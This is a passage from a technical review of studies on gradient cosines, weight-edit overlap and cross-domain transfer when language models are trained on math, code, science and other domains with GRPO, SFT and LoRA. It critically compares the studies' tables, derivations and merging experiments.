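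The signs of the cosines match the transfer results less well than the rankings do. Math's gradient had a negative cosine with almost every other domain's, which would predict that training on math hurts performance in those domains, but the math-trained model still improved on simulation. The rankings also compare only whole domains. Yang and colleagues don't report the correlation between each pair's cosine and the transfer within that pair, which would be a much stronger test.

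Cheng and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment a year earlier on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 3,000 training problems per domain. Their results provide an independent check and are given as percentage-point gains in accuracy over the untrained model. The last column is the average of each row, excluding the training domain.

| Trained on | Math | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Table | Average on other domains |
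|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Table | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 | 5.5 |

Training on math and code again helped other domains least. Simulation and table helped each other more than any other domain helped either of them, and they are also one of the two most closely aligned pairs in TAC. This agreement supports gradient cosine as an indicator of transfer, especially since the two results come from different models and research groups.

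Math's last place is partly an artifact, though. The other domains' averages include their gains on math scores, which rise easily, but math's own average does not. Without the math column, science averages only 2.0 points and falls below math.

The table is harder to reconcile with the cosines in two other respects. First, it shows no drops in score. Code training raised math by 5.9 points and math training raised code by 2.6, although math and code are the most opposed pair in TAC. Second, the gains are asymmetric, which a symmetric measure like the cosine cannot predict. Science training raised math by 16.5 points, but math training raised science by only 5.2.

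The starting point may explain the missing losses. A model fresh from pretraining can learn a lot from reinforcement learning in any domain, such as how to finish its answer in the required form, and this helps it in every other domain. TAC's cosines come from a run that trains on all six domains, so later in the run the model has already learned most of what they share. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that for about the first 50 steps, alignment scores were high for every domain and differed little between them. A negative cosine between math and code at step 150 would mean that more math training reduces the current model's skill in code, but the model could still be at least as good at code as it was before any training. The total weight change over a run can also behave differently from the individual gradients, and Ding and colleagues find that its direction separates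 transfer from damage.

Transfer also depends on which problems represent a domain. When Cheng and colleagues trained on harder math problems instead of a mix, accuracy on a competition-level math test (AIME24) rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but accuracy on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. The cosine between math and code gradients therefore describes two particular sets of problems at a particular difficulty.

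Researchers have carried out something close to the missing pair-by-pair test on robots. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. The experiment used ten manipulation tasks and a separate reinforcement-learning run for each. For every pair of tasks, it compared two quantities:

- the similarity of the weight edits from the two runs, measured as the absolute value of their cosine;
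- the similarity of the two tasks' transfer profiles, where a task's profile lists how much each of the ten trained models improved on it.

The correlation between the two averaged 0.504 and ranged from 0.224 to 0.794 across tasks. Similar weight edits therefore tend to go with similar patterns of transfer, at least for tasks this closely related. But the absolute value removes the sign, so the result can't be used to tell whether opposed edits do harm. It also applies to whole weight edits, not gradients at one moment.

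Luo and colleagues come closer to testing whether the sign of the gradient inner product predicts how training on one task affects another in language models. They argue that, to first order, later training should help earlier tasks if the average inner product between the tasks' gradients is positive. But across five sequences of text and visual tasks, later training lowered scores on earlier tasks slightly, by 2.47 points on average. The comparison is loose because the average cosine of 0.345 comes from only one of the five sequences.

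### Using the cosines to choose what to train on

TAC uses the cosines to schedule training. It averages each domain's cosines with the other five, then rescales the six averages so that the lowest becomes about 0 and the highest about 1. This *alignment score* is relative, so a domain whose average cosine is only 0.05 can score about 1 if all the others are lower.

TAC then combines the alignment score, weighted at 80%, with a *learnability score*, weighted at 20%. The learnability score is based on the average absolute advantage of the domain's recent answers, and it is high when the model gets some answers right and others wrong. A *bandit*, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options while tracking how well each has done, uses the combined score to pick the domain for the next step. It chooses high-scoring domains more often but keeps trying the rest.

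Yang and colleagues compared TAC with three other schedules. One picked domains at random, so domains with equal pools were picked equally often. Another used TAC's bandit with only the learnability score. The third trained on math first and then on the other domains, following *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which had reported consistent gains from this order on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on 14 tests, averaged first within each domain and then across the six domains.

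| Schedule | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| Random | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Math first | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Learnability only | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| TAC | 33.9 | 31.3 |

TAC beat the best alternative by 1.8 points on the Qwen model and 1.6 on the Llama model. The standard deviation over the three runs was at most 0.6 points, except for the learnability-only schedule on Llama, where it was 1.5. In single runs on smaller and larger Qwen models, with 0.6 and 4 billion weights, TAC beat the learnability-only schedule by 1.7 and 1.6 points. TAC also led by 1.5 points when math and science had three times as many training problems as simulation and table. The largest gain over the learnability-only schedule differs between versions of the paper. It is 2.8 points in the scores above and 3.7 in the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

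The two bandits' choices began to differ at about step 50. Learnability in science rose sharply early on, and the learnability-only schedule soon chose science for about half its steps. Science remained its most common choice for the rest of the run. TAC favored science only for a while, then shifted toward table and logic. Logic had a low learnability score but a high alignment score, so a schedule based on learnability alone would have rarely chosen it.

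Removing the alignment score gives the learnability-only schedule, which has the lower scores in the table. Removing the learnability score lowers accuracy only slightly. The alignment score therefore accounts for most of TAC's benefit, but why it helps is less certain. Training on well-aligned domains might benefit the others, as intended, or the score might help by leading to more training on the table and logic domains, which are two of the six in the average.

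Scores by domain, averaged from the individual test results, give some idea of how much each explanation contributes:

| Domain | Qwen3-1.7B, random | Qwen3-1.7B, TAC | Llama3.2-3B, random | Llama3.2-3B, TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 32.5 | 32.6 | 22.7 | 26.1 |
| Code | 58.8 | 59.7 | 53.8 | 55.6 |
| Logic | 13.0 | 18.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 |
| Simulation | 25.9 | 28.8 | 27.5 | 26.5 |
| Science | 26.0 | 27.0 | 23.4 | 25.0 |
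| Table | 34.8 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 35.9 |

Logic and table account for nearly 60% of TAC's total gain over random sampling on Qwen and a little over half on Llama. Extra training on these domains could produce those gains without any transfer. Simulation is a better test of transfer because its gradient was among the closest to table's and TAC did not specifically give it extra training. Simulation's score rose by 2.9 points on Qwen but fell by 1.1 on Llama.

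Yang and colleagues did not include a control that trains on table and logic as often as TAC does, but on a fixed schedule, without using gradients to choose domains. If this control scored as well as TAC, the cosines would have been useful mainly for finding a good mix of domains.

### Math and code improved anyway

TAC gave math and code the lowest alignment scores and trained on both less often than random sampling did. Even so, Llama's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was 46.9% with TAC and 41.9% with random sampling, and its scores on both programming tests were also higher with TAC. On Qwen the differences were small, and accuracy on AIME, the hardest math test, was 5.1% with TAC and 5.3% with random sampling.

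If the negative cosines reliably predicted the results of whole training runs, replacing math steps with table and logic steps should have hurt math through both less practice and interference. Yang and colleagues attribute the actual result to "capability-level spillover", in which training on broadly useful domains strengthens a general ability to solve checkable problems, which then improves math and code. They acknowledge that the cosine does not capture this effect. No experiment in the paper isolates it, and a simpler possible explanation is that the models had little left to gain from extra math problems.

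Either way, the result limits how a negative cosine can be interpreted. It was good enough for deciding which domains to train on less, but it wrongly predicted that those domains would get worse.

The same result bears on the disagreement with *Reasoning Curriculum* over the value of math. Starting with math beat random sampling in TAC's experiments, but only by 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.5 on Llama. Unlike the version Yang and colleagues tested, the original recipe begins with a brief warm-up before the math stage and mixes data from several domains in its second stage. Math might be a good place to start but a poor choice later, when the model has already learned the skills from math that help in other domains. Cosines from early in the run would be the natural way to check this, but the alignment scores barely differed between domains at that point.

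### Are the last four layers enough?

TAC's cosines cover only the last four layers. Yang and colleagues varied the number of layers and found that it affected final accuracy less than their other main settings did. They conclude that the last layers account for most of the alignment between domains, and that the gradient from a few of them matches the gradient of the full model.

The experiment shows only that a schedule based on a few layers works about as well as one based on more. The cosines could vary considerably between layers without affecting the schedule, as long as table and logic still ranked near the top. The schedule may also tolerate a fairly inaccurate signal. Showing where in the model the domains agree would require computing the cosines separately at every depth, on the same batches, and comparing them.

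Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) checked a similar shortcut more directly in *ASTOR*. They trained models on four coding tasks, such as generating programs and writing unit tests, and also used gradient cosines to decide how often to train on each. They compressed the gradient by summing entries within every layer, which keeps some information from the whole depth of the model. The resulting cosines had the same sign as those from full gradients in 92.3% of cases, and the rank correlation was 0.91. Yang and colleagues report no such comparison for their last four layers. Even with Chen and colleagues' method, the sign is most likely to be wrong when the cosine is close to zero, as most of TAC's are.

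The tests of the random projection have the same limitation because they also rely on final accuracy. Accuracy rose by roughly a point as the projection grew to 4,096 numbers, then leveled off, as one would expect if the cosines contain real information. With 512 numbers, the projection error is about 0.044, which is large enough to reorder domains whose cosines differ by a few hundredths.

But Yang and colleagues also found that a matrix of +1s and −1s beat one with normally distributed entries by 0.5 to 0.7 points, which they attribute to the first kind's better tail behavior. In theory, the two kinds should distort cosines almost equally for gradients with millions of entries, unless a few entries dominate, so a good part of that gap is probably chance variation between runs. An effect of one point is not much larger, so it could also be partly chance.

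## Why gradients from different tasks come out nearly orthogonal: math, science, code and logic

The way GRPO computes gradients may partly explain the near-zero cosines in TAC. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* that GRPO cancels whatever the model's answers to a prompt have in common, leaving little for two domains to share. They compare GRPO with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers, here mostly from stronger models.

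### What training on one domain did to the others

Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The four domains were math, science, code and logic. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, where the solver works out who always lies and who always tells the truth. In these runs they used *LoRA*, which freezes the model's own weights and trains small add-on matrices.

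The first experiment compared training on a mix of the four domains to training on them in stages, in the order math, science, code, logic. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | Math | Science | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 15.0 | 31.0 |
| SFT, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| SFT, in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 14.3 | 9.0 |
| GRPO, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 15.7 | 37.0 |
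| GRPO, in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 17.3 | 43.0 |

Staged SFT made the model 23.1% worse, and staged GRPO made it 24.9% better. Both figures are averages of the relative changes in the four domains, and each corresponds to about 8 percentage points.

Most of the SFT collapse is in logic, which lost 22 points while the other domains lost between 0.7 and 4.9. Logic was the last stage, so this is not the usual kind of forgetting, where training on a new task erases an old one. SFT on logic alone raised the score to 35%, so the earlier stages may have left the model less able to learn the puzzles.

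Zhu and colleagues also trained a separate model on each domain. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with SFT first and GRPO second.

| Trained on | Math | Science | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +2.4 / +3.6 | −6.9 / +7.6 | −2.6 / +0.6 | −16.0 / +2.0 |
| Science | −7.4 / +1.2 | +8.6 / +13.6 | −4.5 / +0.9 | −21.0 / 0.0 |
| Code | −2.4 / −0.4 | +3.5 / +3.8 | +0.8 / +2.8 | 0.0 / +3.0 |
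| Logic | −3.6 / +1.8 | +1.1 / +6.1 | −0.9 / +1.1 | +4.0 / +7.0 |

On average, SFT lowered scores in the untrained domains by 5.1 points, while GRPO raised them by 2.3. GRPO's gains in code and logic are about the size of the margins of error, so the only clear transfer is to science. The evidence that GRPO did no harm in the untrained domains is stronger than the evidence that it helped. The two methods also used different training problems and learning rates, so the algorithm may not explain the whole difference.

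### Short edits at right angles

To explain the contrast, Zhu and colleagues compared the weight edits from the single-domain runs. The average length of an edit was 7.4 for SFT and about 0.03 for GRPO. SFT changed 93% of the weights by more than 0.00001, while GRPO changed only about 20% of them by that much. The cosine between two domains' edits averaged around 0.00001 for GRPO. For SFT, its absolute value was between 0.1 and 1, and it was negative for some pairs, such as math and code.

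Length alone could explain much of the difference in harm. At the same angle, an edit about 250 times shorter has a first-order effect about 250 times smaller.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, found a similar but smaller gap in length with Llama-3.1-8B. Their math edits had a length of 6.50 after SFT, 2.36 after SFT on correct answers sampled from the model itself, and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. Using the model's own answers cut the length by a factor of nearly three, and the reinforcement-learning objective cut it by another factor of three.

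The direction of a weight change also affects accuracy, at least for SFT models. Ren and colleagues moved trained models by varying distances in weight space and measured their accuracy. Moving in a random direction barely changed accuracy. Moving farther toward a merger with a model trained on a second task noticeably lowered an SFT model's accuracy, while a reinforcement-learning model's accuracy stayed stable.

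### How the common part cancels

The explanation that Zhu and colleagues give for the small angles starts from GRPO's advantages. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, the advantages $A_1, \dots, A_G$ of the $G$ answers to a prompt always add up to zero. Let $s_k$ be the direction in weight space that makes answer $k$ more likely, and split it into the group's average direction and a remainder:

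$$s_k = \bar s + \delta_k.$$

The gradient for the prompt is then

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k} A_k s_k = \frac{\bar s}{G}\sum_{k} A_k + \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k} A_k \delta_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k} A_k \delta_k.$$

The average direction $\bar s$ disappears, however large it is. For prompts from two domains $i$ and $j$, the expected inner product therefore depends only on the remainders:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{l} A_{i,k}\,A_{j,l}\,\langle \delta_{i,k}, \delta_{j,l}\rangle\right].$$

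SFT has no advantages, so every answer counts fully and the average direction stays.

Suppose four answers to a prompt earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the gradient is

$$g = \frac{s_1 + s_2 - s_3 - s_4}{4} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s_1+s_2}{2} - \frac{s_3+s_4}{2}\right).$$

This is half the difference between the average direction of the right answers and that of the wrong ones.

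A model with four weights illustrates what this does to a cosine. In math, $s$ is (10, 1, 0, 0) for each right answer and (10, −1, 0, 0) for each wrong one. In code, it is (10, 0, 1, 0) and (10, 0, −1, 0). The 10 stands for everything the answers have in common, such as fluent English and a step-by-step layout. In a second version of the example, the domains also share a skill that leads to success, such as checking the result, which adds 1 to the fourth entry for right answers and subtracts 1 for wrong ones.

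| Gradient | Math | Code | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on right answers, no shared skill | (10, 1, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 1, 0) | 0.99 |
| SFT on right answers, shared skill | (10, 1, 0, 1) | (10, 0, 1, 1) | 0.99 |
| GRPO, no shared skill | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| GRPO, shared skill | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.5 |

The shared skill barely changes the SFT cosine, which is high either way, but it raises the GRPO cosine from zero to 0.5.

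One can infer, though Zhu and colleagues do not, that two domains can share most of what the model does, including its language, knowledge and layout habits, and still have a GRPO cosine near zero, because right and wrong answers have those things in common. We should therefore expect a small cosine, and it is weak evidence that two domains are unrelated. Any remaining alignment is more informative, since it comes from features that separate success from failure in both domains. Those features need not be reasoning skills, since finishing within the length limit would also count.

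Ren and colleagues came close to testing the cancellation. They set the advantages of all wrong answers to zero, so the advantages no longer summed to zero, and then merged models trained on different tasks. The merged models lost more accuracy than those trained with full advantages. But the change also made the single-task models worse, with math accuracy falling from 64.6% to 58.5%, and Ren and colleagues did not measure angles.

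### Does cancellation explain the angle?

The cancellation is exact, but its effect on the angle between true gradients is less certain. If answers are sampled exactly from the model's own probabilities, the directions that make each whole answer more likely already average to zero over all possible answers, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and no change in the weights can raise them all. Subtracting a baseline therefore reduces noise in the estimate without changing the expected gradient, apart from the effect of dividing by answer length.

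On this view, the main difference between SFT and GRPO is where the answers come from. In SFT, a teacher's answers move the model, on average, toward the teacher's style, and this direction can be much the same in every domain. Zhu and colleagues took their SFT reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and similar models, which may explain why their SFT edits were so similar. That similarity is unusual for SFT; *DivMerge* (2025), which proposes a way to merge fine-tuned models, reports that cosines between the edits of different tasks are usually close to zero.

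Zhu and colleagues go on to derive a limit on interference. Let $V_i^2$ be an upper bound on the average squared length of the remainders $\delta$ in domain $i$, and $M_i^2$ the same for the full directions $s$ in SFT. The squares of GRPO's advantages add up to $G$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\mathbb{E}\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle| \le V_i V_j \ \text{ for GRPO}, \qquad |\mathbb{E}\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle| \le M_i M_j \ \text{ for SFT}.$$

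In samples of 200 problems per domain, the remainders were about 0.01 long in GRPO, and the full directions were about 7.1 long in SFT. The limit for SFT is therefore roughly 500,000 times higher.

This limits the size of the inner product but not the angle. Two parallel GRPO gradients of length 0.01 would satisfy the limit and have a cosine of 1. Adam also rescales gradients, so a gradient 100 times shorter does not produce a step 100 times shorter.

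For the angle itself, an appendix adds a stronger assumption. Every answer's direction in both domains is $\mu + \epsilon$, where $\mu$ is the same for all of them and $\epsilon$ is only a small fraction $\eta$ as long. Let $\gamma$ be the largest size of the cosine between an $\epsilon$ from one domain and an $\epsilon$ from the other, and $\gamma_{\text{in}}$ the corresponding value for two answers within a domain. Then

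$$|\cos_{\text{SFT}}| \ge \frac{1 - 2\eta - \eta^2}{(1+\eta)^2}, \qquad |\cos_{\text{GRPO}}| \le \frac{\gamma\, G}{1 - \gamma_{\text{in}}\, G}.$$

With $\eta$ = 0.1, the SFT cosine must be at least 0.65. With 16 answers per prompt, $\gamma$ = 0.001 and a negligible $\gamma_{\text{in}}$, the GRPO cosine can be at most 0.016. But once $\gamma$ reaches 1/16, the GRPO upper limit is 1, which any cosine satisfies. GRPO gradients are therefore nearly orthogonal if the remainders are, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs of tasks may have a larger $\gamma$.

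The paper's own measurements do not fit the assumption well. If one direction dominated every answer in both domains, the cosine between a math answer's direction and a science answer's would be close to 1 before any cancellation. It was about 0.1 for SFT and 0.001 for GRPO. The directions of answers to a single GRPO prompt do share a large common part, since the full directions were about ten times as long as the remainders, but this part is hardly shared across domains. Because the GRPO cosine was already 0.001 before cancellation, cancellation can't be the main reason it is low.

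Independent sampling does not explain why the remainders are nearly orthogonal, though Zhu and colleagues also offer it as a reason. They argue that the two domains' answers are sampled independently, and that independent random vectors in many dimensions rarely align. But two batches of math problems are also sampled independently, so the same argument would make their gradients orthogonal, and the model could then learn nothing from them. The relevant quantity is the average of the remainders after weighting by advantage. This average is not zero, and two domains' averages can point the same way even when their answers are sampled independently.

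Noise shrinks cosines, so inferring the cosine between two domains from individual prompts is risky. If every prompt's gradient, in both domains, has a tenth of its length along one common direction and the rest is random, two such gradients have a cosine of 0.01, but averages over 100 prompts from each domain have a cosine of about 0.5.

### Did the LoRA runs share a starting point?

The cosine between GRPO edits is 0.00001, about what two random directions would give in a model of this size. A value this low needs checking, because training on math raised science scores by 7.6 points.

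One possible cause is LoRA, which represents the edit to each weight matrix as a product $BA$, up to a scaling factor. $A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so at first only $B$ can change, and the random $A$ determines which directions the edit can take. The edits from two runs with different random starts could therefore have a low cosine similarity even if both runs trained on the same data.

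Zhu and colleagues used matrices of rank 64, and most of this model's weight matrices take 1,536 inputs. Suppose two runs follow exactly the same gradient and $A$ stays close to its random start. The cosine between their edits is then 1 if both runs have the same $A$, but only roughly 64/1,536, or 0.04, if they have different ones.

Zhu and colleagues do not list random seeds or mention a shared starting point in their training settings. Different starting points would have made the edits look about 24 times less aligned than they were, but that alone would not reduce the cosine between closely aligned edits to 0.00001.

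The two methods could also have started $A$ differently, because Zhu and colleagues ran SFT and GRPO in separate software packages. The SFT runs probably shared a start, since cosines close to 1 would be hard to get from different starts unless training had largely replaced the random numbers in $A$. The GRPO runs may not have shared one. In other runs, the researchers trained all the weights directly, without a random start, and cosines between those edits would settle the question.

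LoRA edits from reinforcement learning can be much more aligned than this. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately on the easy and medium tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark where a model operates simulated apps. The cosine between the two edits rose from 0.002 after the first round of training to 0.103 after the ninth. Random LoRA edits of the same shape had cosines below 0.0001, while edits from two checkpoints of the same run had cosines of about 0.8.

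McClendon concludes that the low value reflects what the models learned and is not an artifact of LoRA. The climb during training partly supports this, since the value for unrelated edits would have stayed near zero. But two checkpoints of one run share a random start, so 0.8 may be too high a standard. Two runs on the same tasks with different random starts would provide a better one.

### Overlapping edits in *To Mix or To Merge*

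Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) report results in *To Mix or To Merge* that appear to contradict the idea that training on different domains makes separate edits to a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then used GRPO to train a separate copy of that model on each domain. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covers math, coding, science and instruction following. It reports that training on different domains changed many of the same weights and that these changes were positively correlated across domains.

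The researchers counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.1% of its size, and about 30% of the weights did. To measure the overlap between two runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In the middle layer they examined, this overlap was between 0.43 and 0.49 for every pair of domains, compared with 0.18 for random sets of the same size.

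A later version keeps both findings but moves them to an appendix. It adds a fifth domain, tool use by agents, and the overlap is 0.45 to 0.48. The overlap between math and coding was about the same in nine layers from the bottom of the model to the top, and it remained well above chance at all five thresholds tested.

Two edits can change many of the same weights and still be orthogonal, because the cosine depends on whether those weights change in the same direction. For example, the edits (1, 1) and (1, −1) overlap completely but have a cosine of zero. In McClendon's runs, the edits overlapped by about 65%, but the changes had the same sign in only 51.9% of the shared weights.

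Part of the overlap may also depend little on the domains. Small weights cross a 0.1% threshold more easily than large ones, so similar sets of weights could count as changed in any run. A run with shuffled rewards would be a better baseline than random sets of weights.

The cosines in *To Mix or To Merge* are positive but modest, and they are higher among math, coding and science than between those domains and the other two. Wang and colleagues included only the weights that both runs had changed, which are a little under two thirds of each run's changed weights. This restriction probably raised the cosines by a factor of about 1.6 at most. They also projected the weight changes to 256 dimensions because they worried that cosines are unreliable in high-dimensional spaces. Projection does not correct for this, and with so few dimensions it adds an error of about 0.06, which is large relative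 to a modest cosine.

Both results can be true, since edits with a cosine of 0.05 or 0.1 are positively aligned but still nearly at right angles. LoRA might explain some of the remaining gap between a modest positive value and 0.00001, since Wang and colleagues trained every copy from the same full set of weights.

The transfer results in *To Mix or To Merge* also show that a ranking by cosine may predict little. Instruction following was less aligned with math than coding and science were, but it helped math most. On the AIME 2025 competition, training on instruction following raised accuracy by 10.4 points, compared with 5.9 for science and 4.3 for coding.

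### Adding the edits together

If edits from different domains are independent, training on each domain separately and adding the edits together should work about as well as training on the domains one after another. Zhu and colleagues based a method, *Parallel-RL*, on this idea. They trained all the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one, and measured the average percentage-point gain over the starting model on six tests.

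| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| A separate GRPO model for each domain | +9.3 | +6.5 |
| One model, GRPO in stages | +10.2 | +7.5 |
| Sum of the GRPO edits | +6.6 | +3.3 |
| Sum of the GRPO edits, then brief further training | +10.7 | +8.0 |
| Sum of the SFT edits | −9.2 | −16.4 |

The GRPO edits combine far better than the SFT edits. Zhu and colleagues report that the summed GRPO edits retain about 95% of the accuracy of the separate GRPO models, but the untrained models would score 77% and 89% by the same measure. The summed edits keep about 70% of the accuracy gained from training in the small model and half in the large one, while staged training keeps all of it. Further training on 5% as many examples recovers the lost accuracy, so summing the edits may be useful even though they interfere.

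In the small model, removing one domain's edit from the sum lowered accuracy in that domain by 7.1 points on average and raised it in the others by 0.6. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the edits are separate. The LoRA results for science are evidence against this. Applied alone, the math, logic and code edits raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, 41.0% and 38.7% respectively. If these gains added up, the three edits together would raise it to 52.4%, but the model with all three scored 38.7%, the same as with the code edit alone. Edits with a cosine close to zero can therefore still interact strongly, perhaps because each makes much the same improvement or because together they move the model too far.

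Zhu and colleagues also found that logic games such as Sudoku and mazes do interfere with math and code under GRPO. They trained the small model on these games, then combined the resulting edit with the math edit. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points on math and 6.0 on the games, relative to the separate models. Combining the games edit with the code edit lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on code and 4.9 on the games. Knights-and-knaves puzzles had combined with math and code with much less interference, so results for one kind of logic problem may not apply to another.

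## Near-zero cosine over the whole model, conflict inside it: math, code, question answering and writing

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that weight edits can interact even when they are nearly orthogonal. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Yang, Ding and Xiong found a similar mismatch in models trained on math, code, question answering (QA) and creative writing. The whole-model cosine between math and QA gradients stayed near zero in a model trained on all four domains together, but in another model trained on the domains one after the other, the QA stage lowered the math score by 6.6 points. They looked for an explanation in individual layers and modules, and then in the curvature of the math loss.

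### Joint and sequential training

All the main runs start from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a four-billion-parameter model that writes long reasoning before answering. Each domain has 5,120 training examples, and GRPO samples eight answers per prompt. In math and QA, a correct boxed answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A program earns the fraction of test cases it passes. For creative writing, the reward is a larger language model's judgment, which is not verifiable in the RLVR sense. The larger model compares the answer with a reference text and gives 1 if the answer is better, 0.5 if the two are comparable and 0 if it is worse.

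The sequential run goes through code, math, QA and writing in that order. At the end of each stage, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation score in the current domain. The math score averages five competition-level tests, and the QA score averages two sets of difficult questions from many academic fields. Each row comes from a single training run.

| Checkpoint | Math | Code | QA | Writing | Average |
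|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 | 53.96 |
| After code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 | 63.90 |
| After math | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 | 64.79 |
| After QA | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 | 63.76 |
| After writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 | 64.25 |
| After more math | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 | 66.39 |
| Joint training | 64.80 | 48.61 | 62.11 | 86.97 | 65.62 |

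Math lost 8.8 points over the QA and writing stages, while code lost only 0.2. One of the math tests, AIME 2025, was also used to choose checkpoints, but math still lost 6.4 points in the QA stage without it.

The near-zero cosine was measured in the joint run, where math reached 64.80, about two points below the 66.84 of a model trained on math alone. Such mild interference is consistent with near-orthogonal gradients. The large performance drop occurred in the sequential run, at weights the joint run never visited, so the mismatch is less puzzling than it first appears. A direct comparison would measure the math and QA gradients at the checkpoint where the QA stage begins.

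The effect of QA training on math also depends on the starting point. QA training alone raised the original model's math score from 43.19 to 55.31, but QA training after the code and math stages lowered it from 66.49 to 59.90. A cosine measured near the original model could therefore have the right sign there but poorly predict the later drop in math score.

Reversing the order of the domains nearly removed the interference. A model trained on QA and then on math scored 65.33 in math, and its QA score fell only from 63.31 to 63.00. Training on writing lowered the math score by 2.2 points at the end of the four-stage sequence, but did not lower it when it came directly after training on math alone.

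Yang, Ding and Xiong repeated part of the experiment with Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model from a different family. Its math score rose from 40.15 to 48.14 during a math stage, then fell to 47.56 during a QA stage. That drop of 0.6 points is less than a tenth of the drop in the main run and could be due to chance, so the second model adds little evidence that QA training generally damages math.

### Small conflicts in a few modules

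Conflict in a few modules may barely change the whole-model cosine. Qwen3-4B has 72 modules, two in each of its 36 layers. If two gradients have the same length in every module, and their cosine is −0.1 in six modules and zero in the others, the whole-model cosine is −0.1 × 6/72, or about −0.008.

The researchers computed the cosine between the gradients of every pair of domains in every module, and tracked the modules with the strongest conflict and the strongest agreement. Both the conflict and the agreement were concentrated in particular parts of the network. The clearest local conflicts were between math and QA, with some between code and writing. But even in these modules, the gradients were close to orthogonal.

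They treat this map as only a hint of where the domains interfere, because a cosine near zero predicts a small first-order effect even within its own module. The lowest cosines could also be a result of selection. Four domains form six pairs, so the map holds 6 × 72 = 432 cosines. If all were independent noise around zero, the lowest would still average about three standard deviations below zero. A cosine that stays negative in the same module across many checkpoints and fresh batches is better evidence of conflict than a single low value. Split-half cosines for each module would show how much of the pattern is noise.

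### Where the edits overlap and which way they point

Weight edits accumulate over a whole run, so they can show a pattern too faint to see in the gradients at any one moment. Yang, Ding and Xiong compared the edits in the four single-domain models, mainly in the MLP blocks. They count each of a layer's 9,728 hidden channels, together with its incoming and outgoing weights, as a *neuron*.

For each domain, the researchers selected the 10% of neurons in every layer whose weights had changed most. They measured the overlap between two domains' sets the same way as *To Mix or To Merge*. The average overlap was below 0.19 for every pair, which they describe as weak.

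An overlap of 0.19 is less weak when compared with chance. Two random sets, each containing 10% of the neurons, would share 1% of all neurons and together cover 19%, for an overlap of about 0.053. At 0.19, the domains would share nearly a third of their most edited neurons, rather than the tenth expected by chance.

The overlaps in *To Mix or To Merge* are much higher in absolute terms but only about two and a half times chance, while an overlap just under 0.19 in the neuron comparison is about three and a half times chance. These ratios are only roughly comparable, because the first study counts individual weights and the second counts the most edited neurons. Still, they give no reason to think that one study found shared edits and the other found separate ones.

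Two domains can also use the same neurons without training editing them. Yang, Ding and Xiong recorded each neuron's average activity on examples from each domain and selected the most active 5% in every layer. The overlap between math and QA was 0.515, compared with about 0.026 for random sets, so the two domains share roughly two thirds of their most active neurons. The researchers call these shared neurons "active routes" and argue that QA training can damage math by changing them.

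High activity is only weak evidence of a shared reasoning circuit, because some neurons may be highly active on almost any English text or whenever the model writes long explanations.

The direction of the edits varies with depth. For neurons heavily edited in both domains of a pair, the researchers computed the cosine between the two changes and averaged it within each layer. Code and math edits were aligned at every depth. Math and QA edits were opposed in layers 3 to 6 and aligned in layers 14 to 21.

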